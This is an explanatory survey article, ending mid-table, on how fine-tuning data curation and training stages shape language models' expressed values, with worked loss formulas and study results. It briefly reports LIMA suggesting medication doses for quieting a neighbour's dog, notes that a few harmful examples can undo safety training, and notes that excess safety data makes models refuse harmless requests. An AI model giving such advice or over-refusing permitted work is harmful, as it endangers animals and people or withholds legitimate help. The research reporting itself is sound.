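# How the choice of fine-tuning data shapes a language model's values

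## What does data curation decide, and how are a model's values measured?

Fine-tuning is the stage of training that turns a language model, which can only continue a text, into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Developers do this by training the model on chosen examples, and data curation means deciding which prompts, responses and labels to use. Most of these decisions aim to improve the model's mathematics, code or helpfulness. Some of the examples also contain judgements about politics, family, work or risk, and the model can learn those judgements too.

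### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text and has not yet been fine-tuned. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how a base model and an assistant model respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, the assistant model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

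A base model picks up opinions from the text it learned from. Asked about immigration, it might argue for open borders, argue against them, or list further questions. The line between base models and assistants is also less sharp than it used to be. Two openly documented model families, *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026), both include some instruction-style data in the last phases of base training.

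Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce chosen responses to chosen prompts. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the response in the dataset $D$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that response. The logarithm splits into a sum over tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it probability 0.5, and 0.11 if the model gives it probability 0.9. SFT therefore rewards only imitation of the responses in the dataset. The formula has no term for whether a response is true or fair, so an answer in favour of immigration can serve as a target as well as an answer against it.

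Preference optimisation works on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

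The chosen response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually after SFT. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. At the start the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected response by 5, the bracket equals 0.1 × 10 = 1, $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, and the loss falls to 0.31.

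Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to raise the probability of a chosen response relative to a rejected one. If both responses take the same side on immigration and differ only in length or tone, the model learns mostly about length or tone. The chosen response need not become more likely, because the loss also falls when both become less likely and the rejected one drops proportionally more.

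Two other methods recur in the research. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate reward model on the pairs, then trains the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for moving far from the reference model. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) uses no reference model. It trains the language model to give the preferred response a higher average log-probability per token than the other response, by a fixed margin.

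### The chain of curation decisions

A series of choices determines whether and how a question reaches a model. An invented example is "My town may open a centre for two hundred migrants. Is that a good idea?"

The people who curate fine-tuning data have to find prompts, and their sources affect which questions the model is trained on and how those questions are phrased. The SFT set for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* holds about 2.27 million examples. A third of them come from one mathematics collection, while WildChat and OpenAssistant, two collections of general conversation, supply about 4 per cent. The question about the migrant centre would most likely come from WildChat, which consists of real exchanges between people and ChatGPT, and it would reflect those users' concerns and phrasing. "Is that a good idea?" invites a different answer from "How can we stop it?"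 Other datasets contain hardly any such questions. Alpaca, an older SFT set, consists of some 52,000 mostly task-like examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written ones. A model that isn't fine-tuned on the question has to generalise from whatever else it has learned.

Next, a person or a model writes the response. For chat and safety prompts, the Olmo developers used DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as the teacher model, meaning that its responses became training data for the new model. R1 might answer the townsman by describing the benefits for local employers, warning about crowded schools, or refusing to take sides. SFT pushes the new model towards whichever answer R1 gave, even if nobody on the team thought about immigration.

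Filters then remove part of the material. The Olmo filters drop examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition, mentions of other developers, or too many Chinese characters. They also drop reasoning that reflects "Chinese political values". That rule is a political judgement. It is defensible for an American developer with a Chinese teacher model, but the published list includes no other country's political values, so an answer about the migrant centre that rests on American assumptions would pass.

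Rewriting data can serve the same purpose as filtering it. *Apertus 1.5* reports that a widely used safety dataset contained refusals of harmless prompts and, occasionally, harmful answers to dangerous ones. The developers had one model regenerate the responses and a second model check them. Whether an evasive reply about migrants counts as needless refusal or proper restraint then depends on those two models.

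Preference data also requires deciding which response is better. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers used a rule of thumb. Across 200,000 prompts, a large model (Qwen 3 32B) wrote every chosen response and a very small one from the same family (Qwen 3 0.6B) wrote every rejected response. The developers intended the responses to differ in the quality of their reasoning. But if the large model tends to weigh both sides of the migrant question and the small one simply says yes, the model trained on the pair also learns to be cautious about saying yes.

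For controversial topics, by contrast, the developers of the first Apertus model drew values from a written charter that outsiders can read and dispute. *Apertus* (2025) describes a separate procedure for these topics, in which an LLM judge, a language model that scores responses in place of a person, applied the eleven articles of the Swiss AI Charter. The charter draws on Swiss and international constitutional norms, and the developers surveyed Swiss residents to check that they agreed with it.

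The last step is mixing, which means deciding how much of each source to include. To do this, the Olmo team trained trial models on a fixed set of 100,000 examples plus up to 100,000 from one source at a time, and compared them on nine benchmarks. Adding WildChat and OpenAssistant raised the score on AlpacaEval, a chat test with an LLM judge, from 19.0 to 38.5. None of the nine benchmarks measures which side a model takes on immigration, so the migrant question's weight in the final mix depends on how its source affects scores for chat, code and knowledge.

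The proportions of the training data also affect how a model behaves. When the Apertus developers repeated their instruction data five times during a late phase of base training, benchmark scores rose but safety behaviour got worse. They attributed the decline to overfitting on the small sets of refusals. The choice among finished candidate models can also depend partly on taste. The Olmo team picked its final version partly by using what it calls "vibe-test" questions.

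### What researchers mean by a model's values

Expressed values are the normative positions a model shows when a question calls for judgement as well as facts, such as whether a town should take in more migrants. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a model's response to a subjective question. They infer values from patterns in the responses and make no claim about the model's intrinsic properties. Their approach draws on the theory of revealed preference, which economists use to infer what people want from what they choose. For example, if a user complains that a job does not match its description, an assistant that suggests reshaping the role expresses "personal agency", while one that suggests using the time to build new skills expresses "professional growth". The researchers extracted 3,307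 such labels from 308,210 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models.

There are practical reasons to measure only a model's behaviour. Whether a language model can hold a conviction as a person does is disputed, and test prompts cannot settle it. Its responses can be observed, and training acts on them directly. They are also what reaches the user, who gets the same advice whether or not anything like a belief lies behind it.

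### The stance distribution

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measure a model's position on a topic by its stance distribution: how often it supports, opposes or stays neutral, averaged over many prompts. For a topic $T$ with a set of prompts $X_T$ they define

$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in X_T,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\big]_{s\in\{\text{support, neutral, oppose}\}}$$

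The test set has 50 questions on each of eleven topics, which the researchers selected from PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. The model under test answers every question five times. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, assigns each answer a probability for each of the three stances. Averaging these probabilities over the five answers and then over the 50 questions gives three numbers for each topic, which sum to one.

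A small example with three questions on immigration shows the arithmetic:

| Question | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A model that answered every question with 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 would get the same average, so the average alone doesn't show whether a model has no firm position or takes firm and opposite positions depending on the question.

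The judge's instructions class a response as neutral if it takes neither side or avoids expressing a stance, so the category includes both careful accounts of the two positions and flat refusals. Bhatia and colleagues sorted 500 neutral examples from WildChat and found that 62 per cent were refusals. The topic labels also vary in how clearly they distinguish support from opposition. The two sides are recognisable for "immigration", but a defence of traditional marriage and a defence of same-sex parents could both count as support for "family and relationship values".

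### The value ranking

The other measure is which of two values a model puts first when it cannot fully serve both. It uses material from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the list of 3,307 values and had language models write user requests that set the two values against each other. They also produced variants in which the user already leans towards one of the two. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and a model then placed the actual responses on that scale.

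Tim, in *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats 43,960 of these requests as contests and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the outcomes. This is the standard way to rank things from pairwise results, and chess ratings rest on the same idea. Every value $i$ gets a strength $\theta_i$, and the probability that value A wins against value B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

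Fitting means finding the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Only the differences between strengths matter, since adding the same constant to every strength leaves the probabilities unchanged.

For OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, "dramatic craft" has a strength of 1.71 and "narrative restraint" has a strength of −0.02. The gap of 1.73 implies that dramatic craft should win about 85 per cent of contests between them. For xAI's Grok-4, the strengths are 3.69 and −3.41, and the gap of 7.10 implies that dramatic craft should win more than 99.9 per cent of the time. An extra term accounts for slanted wording. If a slant towards restraint were worth 1.0, the effective gap for GPT-4.1-mini would shrink to 0.73, and dramatic craft would be expected to win about 67 per cent of the time.

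These contests are only loosely "forced choice", because the model writes a free response and the value with the higher score wins. In one contest, a request for help recovering deleted files from a suspect's hard drive set "legal justice" against "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined, and its response scored 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing. Legal justice therefore won, although the response served neither value well.

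A single ranking also describes some models better than others, fitting Grok-4 fairly well and OpenAI's o4-mini rather poorly. Tim fitted the strengths on 90 per cent of the contests, predicted the rest, and repeated this 50 times with different splits. The predictions were right 88.1 per cent of the time for Grok-4 and 62.4 per cent for o4-mini, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Where the measures are weak

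Both measures depend on an LLM judge. For stances, the checks are reassuring. *Value Drifts* reports that two of its researchers agreed with GPT-4o on 92 per cent of 100 sampled responses, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93.38 per cent of 25,000 cases. But the two models could share a bias, and 100 responses is a small sample for eleven topics. Agreement is lower on finer judgements. When Zhang and colleagues had three leading models decide whether responses complied with OpenAI's published rules of conduct, any two of them agreed only about 70 per cent of the time. The ranking is also partly circular, because Claude 4 Opus writes the scoring scales and is one of the twelve models compared, and the value labels come from conversations with Claude.

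The wording of questions is a harder problem. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists factors that earlier studies found to change a model's measured political position: paraphrase, answer format, the order of the labels, an assigned persona, the identity of the user and the model version. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked models questions from the World Values Survey in three languages. The results changed significantly depending on whether the model reasoned before answering and on the method used to select each word of its output. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) concludes that a single answer to a value question should not be treated as a stable belief unless it stays the same when the question is reworded.

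Both measures ask for free responses, which avoids the problems with label order. Averaging over 50 questions also helps, provided the questions resemble what people ask. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) raises doubt about this, since the way researchers construct test prompts can change the stance they measure.

The values a model states may also differ from those it acts on. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard psychological questionnaire about values and then 15,000 multiple-choice questions about dilemmas from Reddit, with each option representing a different value. The models' two value profiles correlated at only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people. Rewording the prompts changed the questionnaire scores by 9.3 per cent on average and the scenario choices by 2.5 per cent, which is a reason to prefer measures based on concrete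 situations. *Mind the Gap* (2026) links the size of the gap between stated values and choices to how researchers elicit the answers, so it can vary for the same model.

Choosing an option in a described dilemma is different from acting on it. Tim came closer to measuring conduct with an automated auditor that held longer conversations with four models and scored which of two values each one showed. Within a model, the value ranking predicted these scores better than chance. Differences between models' rankings also appeared in the conversations for some pairs of models but not others. The test covered only twenty value pairs, chosen because the ranking predicted clear preferences. In tasks where a model acts, its behaviour can contradict even its plain factual statements. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a model moving through a simple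 grid correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway.

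## Do small curated datasets align models better than large ones?

A few thousand well-chosen examples can produce a model whose answers people and LLM judges prefer to those of a model trained on far more. Researchers have replicated this finding several times since 2023 and have also found cases where it fails. Most of the studies measured which of two answers a judge preferred. These comparisons, like the benchmarks behind Olmo's data mix, don't measure a model's position on immigration, for example.

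### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known case is *LIMA*, short for "less is more for alignment". Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied plain SFT to LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, using 1,000 examples that totalled about 750,000 tokens. They collected 400 question-and-answer pairs from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 tasks from a research collection. They wrote the other 200 examples themselves, drawing on their own interests and those of their friends. They wanted the prompts to vary but the responses to share the style of a helpful assistant.

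Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts. LIMA beat the same base model fine-tuned on the 52,000 Alpaca examples, as well as OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had gone through preference training. But the workers preferred the strongest products of the time, choosing GPT-4 over LIMA in 57 per cent of cases and Claude in 54 per cent. The commonly quoted figure of 43 per cent for LIMA against GPT-4 includes ties as well as wins.

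Alpaca is 52 times larger than LIMA, but a single OpenAI model wrote its responses, while people wrote most of LIMA's. To separate the effects of size and quality, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model on different samples and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its responses from 1 to 6. Filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange examples for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Varied Stack Exchange questions also worked better than the same number of wikiHow articles, whose titles are all "how to" questions. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples made no visible difference.

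That last result applies only to adding more data of the same kind. New kinds of data still helped. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 single exchanges raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis based on these results. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in base training, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format or style to use with users. If so, a small dataset should be enough, because the model has little left to learn. *ABC Align* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2024) describes supporting evidence from a later token-by-token comparison of base and fine-tuned models, which found that fine-tuning had mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic words, such as connectives and safety disclaimers. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025)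 accepts much of this account but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the earlier findings suggested.

The hypothesis is vague about whether taking a side counts as style, which is the point that matters for values. Safety disclaimers are on the list of stylistic words, but they also express a judgement about what the user ought to do. A base model can already argue for or against open borders, so fine-tuning on a small dataset might select a position as easily as a format.

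LIMA's answers show that a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples can take positions. When a user with a crush on a colleague wanted him to leave his girlfriend, LIMA replied, "It is unethical to try to break up a happy couple." When another user planned to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet at night, LIMA recommended an allergy medicine and gave dosing guidelines. The study did not trace either answer to particular training examples.

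### Choosing examples by score

Hand-picking examples is slow, so Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) automated it in *AlpaGasus*. They had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of each of the 52,002 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. They then trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on this subset and on the full set. GPT-4 compared the models' answers, seeing each pair in both orders, and favoured those from the subset-trained models on all four collections of test prompts. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter models' answers to 160 prompts. By majority vote, the model trained on the subset won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64.

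The subset helped because it left out many of the wrong or irrelevant responses in the full Alpaca set, not because it was small. When Chen and colleagues trained on 3,000 or 6,000 examples drawn at random from the 9,229, the models did worse than with all of them, so more good data still helped. Discarding data also lowered the 7B model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 40.86 with the full set to 38.78 with the subset.

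Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, built a more elaborate selector called DEITA. It works in five steps:

1. ChatGPT rewrites each of 2,000 sample instructions five times, making it harder each time, for example by adding constraints or steps of reasoning. It then scores all six versions side by side. A 7B model trained on those scores learns to give any instruction a complexity score $c$.
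2. ChatGPT does the same with responses, rewriting them to be more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed. Another 7B model learns to give any response a quality score $q$.
3. The algorithm multiplies the two scores, $s = c \times q$, and sorts the whole pool from the highest product to the lowest.
4. It goes down the list and compares each example with the most similar one it has already selected. It represents both as vectors, lists of numbers that capture their content, and keeps the new example only if their cosine similarity is below 0.9. (The paper calls this number a distance, but a rule that kept examples at a small distance would collect near-duplicates.)
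5. It stops when it has reached the chosen number of examples, usually 6,000 or 10,000.

Suppose a question about asylum law scores 5 for complexity and 4 for quality, a near-copy scores 4 and 4.5, and a question about a recipe scores 3 and 5. The products are 20, 18 and 15. DEITA keeps the asylum question, skips the near-copy because it is too similar, and keeps the recipe question. The procedure doesn't check which position the asylum answer takes, and the diversity step could even discard a similar question whose answer takes the other side.

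A model trained on 3,000 selected examples scored as well on MT-Bench as one trained on the whole pool of 300,000. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 marks the answers out of 10. Adding more examples raised the score at first and then lowered it. The table compares several datasets used to train the same 13B base model. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of comparisons that a model wins against a fixed reference.

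| Training data | Examples | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 | 4.29 | 41.98 |
| AlpaGasus method | 6,000 | 5.61 | 71.21 |
| Random choice from the pool | 6,000 | 5.84 | 73.91 |
| DEITA | 6,000 | 6.46 | 77.08 |
| Vicuna (user conversations with ChatGPT) | 125,000 | 6.39 | 82.11 |

LIMA and the AlpaGasus method both did worse than randomly chosen examples. The comparison is a little unfair to both, because LIMA has a sixth as many examples, and Liu and colleagues could afford to have ChatGPT score only 50,000 of the 300,000 candidates for the AlpaGasus method. Still, the results show that careful selection does not guarantee an advantage once the pool is good. DEITA beats the much larger Vicuna set on MT-Bench but loses to it on AlpacaEval, which has fewer questions on mathematics, code and reasoning.

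### The thousand longest answers

In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, which used a pool of weaker data, simply choosing the examples with the longest responses worked almost as well as using their trained quality scorer. The MT-Bench scores were 5.65 for length, 5.67 for the quality scorer and 4.93 for random choice.

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained models on only the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. With GPT-4 as judge, the resulting Llama-2-7B model won 46.3 per cent of comparisons against one trained on LIMA and lost 28.3 per cent. It also beat models trained on the full Alpaca set and on the 1,000 examples with the highest AlpaGasus scores. The ranking was the same with Google's PaLM-2 as judge. On the larger Llama-2-13B, however, LIMA was competitive with the long examples.

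ChatGPT had given most of the long examples a score of only 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have excluded them. The two selection rules pick almost entirely different examples, yet both improved on the full dataset, which makes it unlikely that either rule captures what makes data good.

LLM judges may favour long answers, which would make length a hidden criterion in the test as well as in the data. Zhao and colleagues respond that the models trained on LIMA and on the long Alpaca examples wrote answers of similar length, so length cannot explain why one beat the other. This argument does not apply to the models trained on Alpaca and AlpaGasus, which wrote shorter answers. Zhao and colleagues also had people compare the long-example model with the full Alpaca model. Told to ignore length, people preferred the long-example model in 71 per cent of 425 judgements, but they may have found it difficult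 to ignore length when a longer answer contained more.

### Thirty thousand hard questions

The base models in these early studies are now old, but researchers still make similar claims about newer ones. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on 30,000 synthetic examples with Meta's official version, which was trained on more than ten million. To create the synthetic examples, they gave GPT-4o thousands of personas, many of them specialists in fields such as medicine or engineering, and had it write one demanding question for each. GPT-4o then wrote several responses to every question, and they kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

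On AlpacaEval 2, after correcting for length, the model trained on these examples won 32.8 per cent of comparisons against GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 28.4 per cent for the official model. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, the figures were 33.5 and 24.5 per cent. GPT-4o was used both to generate the training data and to judge the results, but the new model stayed ahead when GPT-5 was the judge, by 19.3 to 16.0 per cent.

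The ranking reverses on tests with fixed correct answers, where the official model scored higher than the model trained on PiKa. The official model solved 71.7 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and the PiKa model solved 52.8 per cent. Over six such tests, their averages were 67.4 and 63.5. Yin and colleagues attribute the gap in mathematics to the small share of mathematical questions in PiKa.

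The researchers ran further experiments with sets of 10,000 examples to find what made the difference in chat. Simplifying the questions and regenerating the answers lowered the AlpacaEval score from 31.0 to 21.9 per cent. Keeping the questions equally hard but having Llama 3 70B write the answers lowered it to 14.6 per cent, so the teacher model mattered more than difficulty. PiKa therefore shows that a small set of answers from a strong teacher can do better in chat than a large set from another source, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of size itself. Selecting examples from Magpie-Pro, an existing synthetic dataset, did not help either. The 30,000 examples with the highest reward scores gave 20.9 per cent, compared with 24.1 per cent for all 300,000.

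One of PiKa's published samples shows how a value can enter the data through such a procedure. The prompt asks for an analysis of non-lethal whale research and its "ethical, ecological, and scientific advantages". The response describes Japan as whaling "under the guise of scientific research" and recommends diplomatic and economic pressure to make it stop. The question already leans toward one side of an international dispute, and the response takes that side, though many readers will agree with it. The pipeline filtered samples for difficulty, safety and quality, but not for slant, so a model trained on this one learns a position on whaling as well as some marine biology.

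### When selection changes where a model ends up

These studies compare models after a fixed amount of training. A better score could mean that selection let the model reach a level it could never reach on the full data, or only that the model reached the same level sooner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, call the first effect advancement and the second acceleration. Acceleration saves computing time, but a model trained on the full data for long enough will catch up.

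Wang and colleagues' central result is that selecting data can lead to a better final model only when the training data differ from the target, meaning the kind of text or task the model will have to handle. Selection can then help by removing data that pulls the model in the wrong direction. Without such a difference, training on everything already minimises the right loss. Wang and colleagues derive this in a simplified mathematical model and then test it on language models.

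They also propose a way to look for the gap before paying for any selection. Train a model $\theta$ on the uncurated data and measure its average loss on the target and on the training data. Part of the difference may arise because one text is harder to predict than the other, so subtract the same difference for a reference model that never saw the training data. In the simplest case this gives

$$\Delta = \Big|\big(L_{\text{target}}(\theta) - L_{\text{train}}(\theta)\big) - \big(L_{\text{target}}(\theta_{\text{ref}}) - L_{\text{train}}(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big|$$

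If the trained model's losses are 1.90 on the target and 1.70 on the training data, and the reference model's are 2.10 and 2.05, then $\Delta$ is (1.90 − 1.70) − (2.10 − 2.05) = 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

In one experiment, researchers continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages. When the target was more text of the same kind, $\Delta$ was 0.016. Training on all the pages gave an average score of 17.2 per cent on eight tests, and the best selection method, which kept 60 per cent of the tokens, reached 17.5 per cent. The researchers then changed the target to worked mathematics problems, which raised $\Delta$ to 0.158. Two methods that selected data for this target reached 27.1 and 31.3 per cent. Three methods that scored examples without considering the target stayed below 15 per cent, which is worse than random selection.

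Wang and colleagues used small models and did not test chat data or values, but their account fits the older results on chat. Alpaca contains many bad responses, so it is far from what judges reward. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, selecting for quality raised the MT-Bench score by 0.74 on the weaker pool and by 0.35 on the stronger one.

If the same logic holds for values, a developer who wants to improve them through data selection has to say what the target is, for instance by writing model answers on immigration and family. A general quality score targets only the values that are already part of the judge's idea of quality. The diagnostic might not help much either. Wang and colleagues warn that average losses can miss some differences between two bodies of text, and a political slant in a few hundred answers could easily be one of them.

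### Where small sets lost

Some of the clearest failures of small curated datasets come from languages other than English. Weber, Thellmann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning*, translated LIMA into German, French, Italian and Spanish. They compared it with Bactrian-X, which pairs translated instructions with ChatGPT responses and has 64,000 training examples per language. On a multilingual 7B model, Bactrian-X generally gave better results even when the researchers cut it to LIMA's size, so its advantage did not come only from its size. The full Bactrian-X set did better still. Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model, performed well with both kinds of data.

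Weber and colleagues conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis does not hold in general for mid-sized models. A weaker base model may have more to learn in fine-tuning. Translation may also have made LIMA less effective, since jokes and poems do not translate well. GPT-4 assigned the scores, and in a German test it agreed with human judges on only 39 per cent of the first answers, while the human judges agreed with one another on 56 per cent.

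*IKS-Instruct* (Singaravelu, Muruganantham et al., 2026) fine-tuned 7B models on successive versions of a dataset for teaching Indian knowledge systems, such as Vedic mathematics and traditional methods of recitation. The model trained on 13,882 examples scored 6.39 out of 10, and the one trained on about 20,000 scored 6.33. The team then cut the dataset to 7,130 examples that met strict standards for sources, language and technique. This made the data cleaner by several measures, but the model's score fell to 6.12.

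The differences are small, and the versions differed in more than size. The best version was about 61 per cent Tamil, unlike the later ones, and the curated version contains 1,693 newly written examples. The case is still instructive because the five LLM judges scored something close to values. Their twelve criteria included grounding in Indian scholarly tradition and adherence to traditional rather than Western teaching principles. Singaravelu and colleagues filtered the data partly for high judge scores, but the resulting model did not score higher.

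How far a dataset can shrink also depends on the dataset. Khera, Ghosh and Dutta (2024), in *Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models via Data Sampling*, studied preference data with KTO, a method that labels single responses as good or bad instead of using pairs. They tracked how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to reference answers as training went on, and fitted the curve

$$R(x) = r - (r-a)\,e^{-bx}$$

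where $x$ is the percentage of the data used, $a$ is the starting win rate, $r$ is the ceiling and $b$ is the speed of approach. Take an invented start of 10 and a ceiling of 25. If $b$ is 0.3, a tenth of the data already gives a win rate of 24.3. If $b$ is 0.05, the same tenth gives only 15.9.

In one study, fine-tuning on 3.5 per cent of a dataset from Anthropic, about 3,000 examples, worked better than using the whole dataset. Two other datasets required 10 per cent for a comparable result, about 2,800 and 12,200 examples respectively. The study's selection method beat random choice on all three. But $r$ is a ceiling on GPT-4o's approval, so the win-rate curve could flatten while the model's stance on some topic was still shifting.

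### Small datasets aimed at values and safety

In *LIMA*, 13 of the 200 training examples that the researchers wrote paired a toxic or malicious prompt with a response that refused in part or in full and explained why. The trained model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It failed mostly when the intent was implicit, as in the prompt about the neighbour's dog. With so few prompts, the true rate of safe responses could plausibly be between about 63 and 90 per cent. There was also no comparison model trained without the 13 examples, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

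Despite this thin support, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, presents LIMA as a lesson in using less data and adds that fewer, more diverse examples reduce the risk of introducing bias. LIMA's experiments did not measure bias. A small set could also increase bias, because each example has more weight. Each of LIMA's examples makes up a thousandth of the data, and the model trained on it between five and ten times. If the set has only one answer about immigration, no other example can balance it.

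The most direct test of a small values dataset came before LIMA. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) wrote down the positions they wanted a model to take on sensitive topics, then fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on 80 question-and-answer texts that reflected those positions. Human raters scored how well the new answers matched the written positions, and software scored their toxicity. The models did better on both measures than the original GPT-3 models and than control models fine-tuned on other text. The effect was larger in larger models. A better score on the first measure means closer agreement with a published list of positions, so readers who reject those positions may not consider it an improvement.

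In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) found that mixing a few hundred safety examples into a larger set of ordinary instructions, about 3 per cent of the total, made LLaMA models substantially safer with little loss of helpfulness. Adding too many made the models refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. A handful of harmful examples can also undo much of a finished model's safety training.

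An organisation can use the same approach to give a model its own principles. Seneque and colleagues at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, a public broadcaster, produced 897 training examples from its news articles, its published AI principles, and questions and answers that staff had reviewed. Training on these examples raised Llama 3 8B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, by a relative 23.5 per cent. The researchers also report a relative improvement of 77.5 per cent on a test of social bias, but this came from placing the broadcaster's principles in the instructions to GPT-4-Turbo, a much larger model, without fine-tuning.

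The broadcaster made its own data partly for the sake of legitimacy. LIMA takes some of its examples from Reddit, and Seneque and colleagues imagine having to explain a biased answer to the public by saying "It was aligned using reddit threads!" A small dataset has an advantage here because a person can read all 897 examples, or all 80 of Solaiman and Dennison's, and object to particular ones, which nobody can do with ten million.

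These experiments don't test whether small datasets instil values more reliably than large ones. Solaiman and Dennison compared training on 80 value-laden texts with training on none, and Bianchi and colleagues varied the amount of safety data within a larger mixture. A fair test would train one copy of a base model on 1,000 examples and another on 50,000, with the same positions in the same proportions, and then compare how often each model takes each position. The studies that compared small sets with large ones measured helpfulness, accuracy or a judge's preference, and a model can improve on all of these while its stance on immigration moves in either direction.

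## At which stage of fine-tuning are the values set?

Developers usually fine-tune a model in stages, starting with SFT, followed by preference optimisation and often a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Each stage has its own data, so anyone who wants to know why a model favours open borders, for example, has to know which dataset to inspect. In most experiments so far, expressed values changed most during SFT. Preference optimisation can change them as much when the preferred and rejected responses take opposite sides, and in Olmo 3 it worked against what SFT had taught.

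### Value drift during SFT

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models: Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). They ran SFT on each model separately with WildChat and with Alpaca, making three passes over the data. They saved copies of each model during training and asked every copy their 550 questions on eleven topics.

They describe the results with two numbers. Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance $s$ on a topic $T$ between the start and the end of a training stage:

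$$M_s(T) = v_{\text{end}}(T)_s - v_{\text{start}}(T)_s$$

If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift magnitude for support is +0.15. Drift time is the share of training steps that pass before a stance comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. A stance that first comes within that margin at step 200 of 1,000 has a drift time of 0.2.

To find out what the datasets themselves contain, Bhatia and colleagues retrieved the examples that most resembled their test questions and had GPT-4o label the stances. WildChat was mostly neutral (72.3 per cent) and Alpaca mostly supportive (67 per cent). An earlier version of the paper gave 62.8 and 61.9 per cent, so these profiles are rough estimates. The models moved in the matching directions, as the drift magnitudes for Llama 3B show:

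| Topic | WildChat: support | WildChat: neutral | WildChat: oppose | Alpaca: support | Alpaca: neutral | Alpaca: oppose |
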